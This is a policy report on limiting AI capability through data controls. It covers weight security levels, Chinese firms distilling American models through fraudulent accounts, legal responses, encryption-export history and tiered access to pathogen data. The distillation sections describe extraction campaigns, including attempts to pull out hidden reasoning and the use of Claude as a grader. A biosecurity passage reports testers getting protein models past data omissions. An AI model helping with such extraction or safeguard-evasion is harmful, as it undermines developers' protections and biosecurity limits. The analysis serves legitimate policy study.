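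### How well can a developer guard the file?

Export law works on people who ask for permission, and a thief doesn't ask. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels of protection according to the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
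| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

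The limit on outgoing data relies on the file's size. If the only link out of a secure system carried 10 megabits a second, the 13-minute transfer would take more than nine days, which would give guards time to notice it. The same link could carry text answers to about 6,000 users at once, assuming each receives 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure would be extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

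They disagreed even more about the most capable states. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder such a state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist.

Two years later, developers still seem well short of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft written with AI companies and government partners, describes some of its requirements as "significant departures from current day standard practice". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in the field.

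*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, under which the company's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This makes ASL-3 roughly equal to RAND's SL3. Under the policy, protection against theft by state-level adversaries would need a higher standard. Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by about 30 governments. The security levels AI companies have actually reached aren't public, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

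The *International AI Safety Report* also found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND's government sources said that the public never hears about most attacks by well-funded states. Weights have leaked, however, after developers gave them to others. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with outside researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024 through a customer's employee. ECCN 4E091 addressed this kind of risk better than it addressed hacking, because it tied some foreign transfers to secure storage.

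*AI Security Priorities* warns that theft of a model's weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That seems too high for a model already on the market, since Chinese developers trail by about four to eight months without stealing the weights. It could be right for an unreleased model that was far ahead. Developers can also close the gap by training on American models' answers, which US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing (Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

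Weights are at least easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because a terabyte of data is too much for anyone to memorize and repeat. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation.

### Secrecy, security or export law?

Secrecy is mainly what keeps frontier weights out of rivals' hands today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best weights private because they make money by selling access to the models. Their security probably stops most criminals, but it may not stop a determined intelligence service. Export law does very little to protect the weights, and it did little more while the regulations included ECCN 4E091, because officials never enforced that control.

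A new export control on model weights would mostly forbid sales that developers don't want to make. It could still help if a failing developer tried to sell its model abroad, or if a company wanted to store copies in a poorly guarded foreign data centre. But a file that stays on a server in Virginia isn't an export, so export law can't require its owner to protect it. If the main danger is a foreign intelligence service breaking into an American data centre, Congress would need to pass a domestic security law, with inspectors who test whether the protection works.

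## Can a government stop rivals from learning from a model's answers?

A company that can't get a model's weights can still learn a lot by asking it questions. It can use the answers for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers everywhere distil their own large models to make small, cheap versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distil American models without permission.

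### From probabilities to written answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave the technique its name in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A network that reads handwritten digits gives each digit a score, then turns the scores into probabilities:

Probability of a digit = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all digits

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Suppose the network is given an image of a 2 and scores "2" at 10, "3" at 4 and "7" at 1, with the other digits too low to matter.

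| Digit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 8% |

A student model learns little more than the right answer at a temperature of 1, but at 4 it also learns that an image of a 2 looks a bit like a 3 and less like a 7.

In the Google test, a small network with ordinary training misread 146 of 10,000 digits. When it also learned to match a larger network's probabilities, it misread 74, close to the larger network's 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to underpredict 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits. Withholding data from a rival therefore works less well if the rival can query a model trained on that data.

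Companies that sell access to language models show customers the text and at most a few of the probabilities, so distillation now mostly uses written answers:

1. The developer collects questions in the subjects it cares about.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for example by checking a mathematical result or running code against tests.
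4. The student learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as it would with any other text.
5. The developer may continue with reinforcement learning, sometimes using the teacher to grade the student's attempts.

### What the student learns

DeepSeek published some of the clearest measurements in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller models on them. The table gives scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and on the GPQA-Diamond science questions.

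| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's output | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| The same Qwen model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's output | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The larger Qwen model improved far more when trained on R1's examples than it did from over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without them. The 7-billion-parameter student model scored six times as high as GPT-4o on the contest but no higher on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge.

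A model can improve substantially by training on very few of a rival's answers. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%. With 59,000 examples, the score reached only 53.3%. Most likely the model had already learned the mathematics and learned from the examples to work through a problem at length.

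A study by Shanghai Jiao Tong University found something similar in November 2024. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The material was all mathematics, but the model also got better at open-ended questions and agreed with users' mistakes less often. It didn't get better at short factual questions. The researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

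*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an older paper by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, suggests more caution. They trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT, and the models mostly picked up its style. Human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover.

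Distillation thus works well for particular skills if the student model already has a good base of knowledge. It saves a developer much of the research and computing that come after pretraining but little of the pretraining itself, so a company with no chips couldn't use it to build a model the size of Kimi K3.

### Does hiding the reasoning help?

In 2026, OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a teacher model's full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that ordinary users see, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

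So hiding the reasoning offers some protection. But the comparison doesn't show how much the second group gained over a student with no teacher, which is what a government would most want to know. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, and the reported tests cover only one field.

Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop a developer from training on the model's grades, which are useful without any explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades for reinforcement learning.

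A developer can also change how its model selects words so that other models learn less from its answers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a method for this in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. It made the model's reasoning much less useful for training other models, but stronger versions also made the model's own answers less accurate.

### How much distillation have companies found?

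Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and sought Claude's coding and tool-use abilities, according to Just Security. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*).

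These counts are a poor guide to how much anyone gained. If 1,000 good examples can nearly double a contest score, 150,000 could be plenty for a narrow purpose. The counts do show why the practice is attractive. If each of the 28.8 million answers had 1,000 tokens, they would total about 29 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. At $15 per million tokens, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would cost about $430,000. Coding sessions use more tokens than that, but even $4.3 million would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

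By its own count, OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026 and aimed to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

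Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an investigation that AsiaOne carried in November 2026. The documents show distillation spreading from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the material. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate teams of agents.

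Beijing encourages distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, though the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. The review is good evidence that the practice is common and fairly open. It can't show how much of a leading Chinese model's ability came from American models' answers, because the studies it describes mostly concern smaller models and teacher models that were no longer the best available.

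### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In April 2026, the White House accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, its technology chief, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, but he did not explain how the government knew. Fable had only recently come out, so Moonshot could probably have used its answers only in the last stages of K3's training.

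The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the fullest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

Some details don't fully support the charge. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on models including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and the other two several months later. The agencies may mean later updates to V3 and R1, but DeepSeek can't have used answers from those three models to train the original versions, which were the ones that alarmed investors. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b,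 which OpenAI published under a licence that lets people build on it freely.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to the state newspaper (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

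The two governments agree about more than this exchange suggests. Kratsios and the security agencies both call distillation legitimate in itself. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they promised nothing specific. The governments disagree mainly about whether using fake accounts and breaking contracts makes distillation theft. The ministry is probably right that American companies have trained on Chinese models' output, but DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so the two cases aren't equivalent.

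### Is it the main reason the gap narrowed?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

DeepSeek's research supports the second view. Before making R1, DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from a teacher. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek told reviewers at *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, though the web data used to train V3 contained some answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers may have helped, but other laboratories have since used similar reinforcement learning to improve their own models.

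Distillation probably saves Chinese developers a useful amount of time in copying a new skill. Companies probably wouldn't send tens of millions of requests if the answers were of little use, and one source in The Business Times partly blamed better defences for the delay to Z.AI's next model. But public evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the main reason for Chinese developers' progress, and that explanation is convenient for officials whose chip controls haven't stopped the gap from narrowing.

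### The available levers

| Lever | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Let a company close accounts and sue | In force as private contracts |
| Customer checks | Keep out barred users | Mostly the companies' choice |
| Hidden reasoning | Makes answers less useful for training | Lawful, and the companies' choice |
| Detection and bans | Raise the cost of collecting answers | Voluntary, on federal advice |
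| Trade-secret law | Allows damages and court orders | In force, but may not cover distillation |
| Entity List | Requires licences for exports to named companies | In force; latest additions concern chips |
| 2022 law on intellectual-property theft | Allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets | In force, with the same doubt about coverage |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would name and punish offenders | Out of House committee; still pending in mid-November |
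| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would set voluntary standards | House bill, announced in October |

OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. These terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so a company that later gets the answers from someone else has not breached them. Copyright offers little help because American law requires a human author and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the output.

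Trade-secret law might go further. The federal statute lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, but forbids acquiring the secret through misrepresentation, which could include opening accounts under false names. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could make the same argument about millions of answers, but even if it won, it would still have to collect damages from a defendant in China. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says existing laws on trade secrets and computer fraud are probably not enough against state-backed campaigns.

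The Entity List works better as a punishment than as a barrier, because a listed company can still query an American model. BIS doesn't count the use of software over the internet as an export. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, yet the security agencies say it had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). BIS did add Megaspeed and six other companies on 25 November, but it did so because of the risk of chip diversion (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*).

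The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which would protect closed-source American models. It would order an assessment of foreign extraction, create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions and Entity List placement, according to FDD Action (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

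The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies heavily on terms of service. A company can rewrite its terms at any time, so private lawyers would in effect decide what triggers federal sanctions. Sun Media, a Taiwanese news service, reports a better test, which would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also reports the complaint that the government could put a company on the public list based largely on an American competitor's claims. Given the dates in the September advisory, it seems reasonable to ask for a published summary of the evidence.

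The AI Cyber Defense Act is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and then write voluntary standards, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, worries that China can stay six to twelve months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend", then overtake American companies if those companies run out of funding.

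A government could also restrict who may use a model. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026 requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. The reported reason was weak safeguards rather than distillation. Chen and Li, drawing on the Financial Times, describe the result as a temporary curb on foreign access. Such a requirement is much broader than the usual rule on software, and it could reduce distillation considerably. But it also cuts off every legitimate customer abroad, and a foreign company could still try to get an account in the United States.

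### What the defences cost other people

OpenAI, for one, charges customers for reasoning tokens they can't see. When the reasoning is hidden, it is hard for a bank to find out why a model made a mistake, and outside safety researchers can't study how the model reached a harmful answer. In 2025, OpenAI also began asking organisations for identification before they could use some advanced models. Identity checks are a bigger burden for a student or a start-up abroad than for a large company.

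Detection also catches honest customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones. The security agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Banning the accounts seems fairer, because an honest customer who is banned can at least appeal. One who gets altered answers may never know they are worse, and could use them in medical software or a published study.

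Academic researchers often use strong models to build training sets. In 2023 a Stanford team made its Alpaca model from 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $500. Alpaca helped many universities study models they could not have afforded to train. A broad legal definition of extraction could put similar work at risk, so any law needs an exemption for research.

Critics can also accuse American developers of hypocrisy. The developers built their models largely on other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying, and Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are suing them over it. A company that defends its own training as fair use will find it awkward to argue that training on its answers is theft. It has a stronger case against rivals that use false identities or evade a ban, since those acts would be wrong however courts rule on training data. But many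 publishers also prohibit scraping in their terms of service. If Congress makes breaching an AI company's terms grounds for sanctions, publishers will reasonably ask why their own terms deserve less protection.

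## Should data flows be controlled to limit AI capability?

Even an effective control on data might not be worth having. A government could probably keep a new virology dataset away from most people, but if that slowed vaccine research by a year, the control might cause more deaths than it prevented. No control on ordinary web text could work, so the harms of one hardly need weighing.

### The case for control

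Data on how a virus behaves is expensive to produce because measuring it takes a laboratory, trained staff and months of work, whereas a developer can rent chips by the hour and download programming tools for free. For this reason, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, think data controls may be among the most effective ways to keep dangerous biological abilities from spreading. The usual alternative is for the model to refuse dangerous requests. A chatbot can do this, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a model trained on DNA or proteins can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request.

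Supporters think data controls can be useful without being perfect. In *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, described the controls as a form of delay. She wants governments to use the time to build systems that detect new pathogens and clean indoor air. If they did neither, the controls would only postpone the danger.

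Data can also weaken chip controls, because a laboratory that buys expert solutions or distils a stronger model needs less hardware of its own. This is a good reason to control data flows, but such controls might not be enforceable.

### The case against

Copying data costs almost nothing, and one leak is enough. Suppose 12 organisations hold a dataset and each has a 2% chance of losing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them loses it within five years is:

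1 − 0.98^60 = 70%

With three holders, the chance falls to 26%. The 2% is invented, but the comparison shows why a control is much more likely to work when few people have the data.

A rival may not need the restricted data, because it can collect or simulate similar data, or buy it from a third country. Meanwhile, controls on data flows burden honest users, including scientists who can't check one another's results and companies that can't combine records from different countries.

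Secrecy also makes it harder for governments to learn what other people's models can do. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders can't easily evaluate the abilities a model might gain from a closed or state-controlled dataset.

If the United States required licences to export training data, other governments would probably do the same. China already reviews exports of "important data", and an American licence requirement would make it harder for the United States to object to such controls elsewhere. American developers have a lot to lose if these controls spread, because they train on text from around the world and sell their products globally.

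### Encryption in the 1990s

The closest precedent is America's control of encryption exports. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department regulated most encryption as a weapon. The only versions companies could easily export were weak ones, usually with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

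In August 1995 a French student used spare computers to break the encryption on a message from the foreign version in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a book that contained encryption programs, but not a disk containing the same programs. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, later took its code out of the country as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

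Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour. The majority held that programmers use source code to communicate with each other, so it can be speech protected by the Constitution. But the court stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

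The rules were unlawful because of their licensing procedure, which gave officials wide discretion, set no firm limit on how long the whole process could take, and allowed almost no judicial review. Internet Library, a legal website, notes that one of the two judges in the majority also found merit in the dissent, so even this narrow win was shaky.

FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that it was a "huge 'if'" whether the decision would remain law. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A similar ruling by another appeals court in 2000 still stands.

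In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single review. It also let people publish source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits were part of the reason, but online shops also needed strong encryption. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were mostly sending customers to foreign suppliers.

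The export controls on encryption failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it, but they left most ordinary users abroad with weak encryption for several years, because that was what came with their browsers. A control that is easy to evade can therefore still delay widespread use. It can also do damage long after it ends. In 2015 researchers found that millions of websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that attackers could trick many browsers into using them.

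The analogy with AI data breaks down in several places:

- *Replacement.* A good mathematician can write a new encryption program from published theory. Nobody can work out from theory alone how a particular virus will behave or what an unseen radar transmits.
- *Users.* Almost everyone who shops or banks online needs encryption. Very few people need measurements of what makes a virus more contagious, so a control on them affects far fewer.
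- *Size.* Volunteers could print PGP, but nobody could print half a million hours of drone video. This helps less with biology. A table of every single change to a stretch of protein 200 units long has 200 × 19 = 3,800 rows, which fits in an email.

The First Amendment may make data harder to restrict than code. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A scientist who wants to publish a table of results may have a stronger claim than Bernstein did, because nobody can run a table as a program. Any American control on unpublished research will therefore need the clear criteria, deadlines and real right of appeal that the encryption rules lacked.

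### Five levels for pathogen data

Pathogen data is the hardest case because the potential harm is enormous and open sharing has saved many lives. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Science* that would sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after the safety levels of biological laboratories. Their companion paper gives the details. "Functional data" here means measurements that link a virus's genes or proteins to what the virus does.

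| Level | What it covers | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users with an account, whose downloads are logged |
| 2 | Functional data on viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Functional data on human viruses, such as how they spread or evade immunity | Users with approval for a particular project |
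| 4 | Data on variants more contagious, harmful or evasive than natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where the data stays on a secure system and users run their code there. England's OpenSAFELY already does this with patient records.

The rules would cover only new data and lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and handle the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be independent because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs much of the current oversight, also funds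 the research. They designed these procedures with past failures of research oversight in mind, but the procedures would also help defend the rules in court.

Nobody knows how much data the four restricted levels would cover. When asked whether 99% of data would stay open, Pannu called that "a pretty good guess" but said there were no numbers to base it on. She thought the top levels might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. *BioTIER* (2026), a separate scheme for sorting biological topics, also puts only a "minute proportion" of biomedical knowledge in its highest-risk group.

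Controlling even a small share of the data can affect many scientists. NIH's main archive of raw genetic sequences holds more than 50 petabytes, so 1% of it would be 500 terabytes. That is about 50 times the size of Evo 2's training data at one byte per letter, though raw sequences contain a lot of repetition. Level 1 would also cover the everyday work of anyone who sequences a plant or animal virus, but it requires little more than an account.

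The proposal has different targets from chip controls. Pannu is mostly worried about small groups and lone attackers. She thinks governments have little use for a pandemic weapon that could infect their own people, and that China has as much interest in preventing one as the United States. An export control would therefore be a poor tool, since it would require a hospital in Nairobi to apply for a licence but let an anonymous user in the United States download the same file.

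### What the critics say

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) makes the main scientific objection to such controls. Researchers can't usually tell in advance which data points give a model a dangerous ability, and the same data may support a useful one. For example, a model that can predict what makes a virus harmful may also help confirm that a virus used to carry a vaccine is harmless. The report concludes that developers would have to leave out large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

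This objection is stronger against leaving data out of all models than against the five levels, which would let approved scientists train on the data. But it does reveal a weakness in Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that functional data matters most, since they admit that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If sequences turn out to be enough, a control on functional data will miss much of the danger, and an effective control would have to cover far more biological data.

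Work on existing models gives both sides some support. A group including some of the people who wrote the proposal trained Evo 2 further on genomes of the human viruses that its developers had left out. The model became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity, so the omission had limited it, but further training can partly undo that limit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers also got ESM3, a protein model with a similar omission, to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts. A control on new data can't fix either problem and could only stop future, more informative datasets from becoming public too.

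Those datasets may not stay scarce for long. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* calls the lack of functional data a current barrier, but notes that automated laboratories are taking over more of its production. A control adopted now would probably be worth more than the same control adopted in ten years.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the critics' best practical example. Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing designs well before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, argues that many early studies of the virus's spike protein would have fallen into level 3 or 4. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

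Pannu herself mentioned that the Chinese researcher who released the genome had not asked the government's permission. If the law had required permission, the world might have waited longer for the genome. An automatic exemption for any newly discovered human virus would avoid that delay, but nobody could recall the data if the outbreak died out. Given how much a few weeks mattered in 2020, the exemption still seems the better default for genomes, with the panel ruling only on the riskiest experiments.

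The effect on everyday science depends on the level. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* argues that registration does not slow research, since many heavily used databases already require it. That is persuasive for level 1, but requiring approval for each project could slow research. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and their decisions are hard to appeal. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports the worry that badly designed safeguards would most burden poorly funded researchers, who depend on open tools.

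A secure environment also limits what scientists can do with AI. NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health and genetic records, lets researchers build a model inside its system but not take it out. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the same rule to models trained on the most hazardous data. A laboratory would then need enough secure computing power on site, so they want Congress to help pay for it.

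A well-run secure platform could bring some benefit in return by putting more American biological data in one place. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that this data is already scattered across systems that don't work together.

### Which allies should see military data?

Secrecy laws already cover most military recordings, so an armed force mainly has to decide who gets access to them. Antoniuk reports that the British government called Ukraine's collection a "goldmine of battlefield data". Under an agreement with Britain, Ukraine is getting access to British AI technology in exchange for this data, according to Mukhina. Ukraine could not have made that trade if it had published the footage.

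Admitting an ally makes sense if its weapons will improve enough to justify the added risk of a leak. Refusing one is also risky, because its drones might be unable to distinguish decoys from missile launchers in a future war.

Intelligence services have a long-standing rule that a country may not pass on an ally's secrets without permission, but how this applies to a model trained on those secrets is less clear. If a British company trains a targeting system on Ukrainian footage and sells a third country drones that use it, the sale passes on some of what the system learned from the footage. A drone that crashes behind Russian lines may also give Russia the model. Agreements to share such data should therefore specify who may buy the trained models and how the drones must protect them.

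Battlefield footage goes out of date, so a leak three years from now would do less harm than one today, whereas a finding about what makes a virus more contagious could stay dangerous for decades.

### A test for each kind of data

A control on data flows has a good chance of working only if the data is scarce, potent, held by few people and not yet public. A rival can collect data that isn't scarce and gains little from data that isn't potent. If many people hold the data, one of them will probably sell it or lose it, and if it is public, the rival can download it.

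| Data | Scarce? | Potent? | Held by few? | Not yet public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | No | Yes, in bulk | No | No |
| Expert solutions and practice environments | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Robot recordings | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Long-term medical and genetic records | Partly | For medicine | No | Mostly |
| Existing virus genomes | No | Yes | No | No |
| New functional data on dangerous viruses | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
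| Battlefield video | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Signals from military radars and jammers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Measurements from advanced chip factories | Yes | For chipmaking | Yes | Yes |

Only three kinds of data do well on all four criteria: military signals, factory measurements, and new functional data on dangerous viruses. Secrecy rules and export law already cover the first two, but the third still lacks a control designed for it.

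Of the remaining kinds of data, expert solutions come closest to justifying controls, because they are very important to current models. A licence requirement could raise Chinese laboratories' costs but probably wouldn't delay them much. The case for controlling battlefield video fails mainly because Russia has its own, and the American company's archive that Hale describes suggests that Ukraine's isn't closely held either.

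The test does not account for the benefits lost by restricting data. Data could meet all four conditions and still be worth releasing, as the spike-protein studies were in early 2020.

### Disagreements over facts and over values

Experiments could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could train the same model with and without functional data to see how much the data adds to its capability, or measure how long scientists wait for approval at each level. If functional data added little, levels 2 to 4 would lose most of their justification, regardless of one's views on openness.

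People with similar values also disagree about what would work. WHO members are negotiating a system under which countries share samples and genomes of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines. In a letter published in Third World Network's *WHO* (2026), scientists and campaign groups want the system to identify everyone who receives the data and bind them by contract, partly because of the risk from AI. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, also wants companies to share the benefits, but doubts that withholding data would give countries much leverage, because companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere and tracing who used which sequence may be impractical. He would instead impose benefit-sharing obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its vaccine.

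Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says it is worth trying to prevent the worst case "even if we're unsure exactly when it might happen". That is a judgement about how much everyday scientific progress to give up to protect against a rare catastrophe. Someone who thinks scientists everywhere have an equal right to pathogen data could accept her estimate of the danger and still reject the controls.

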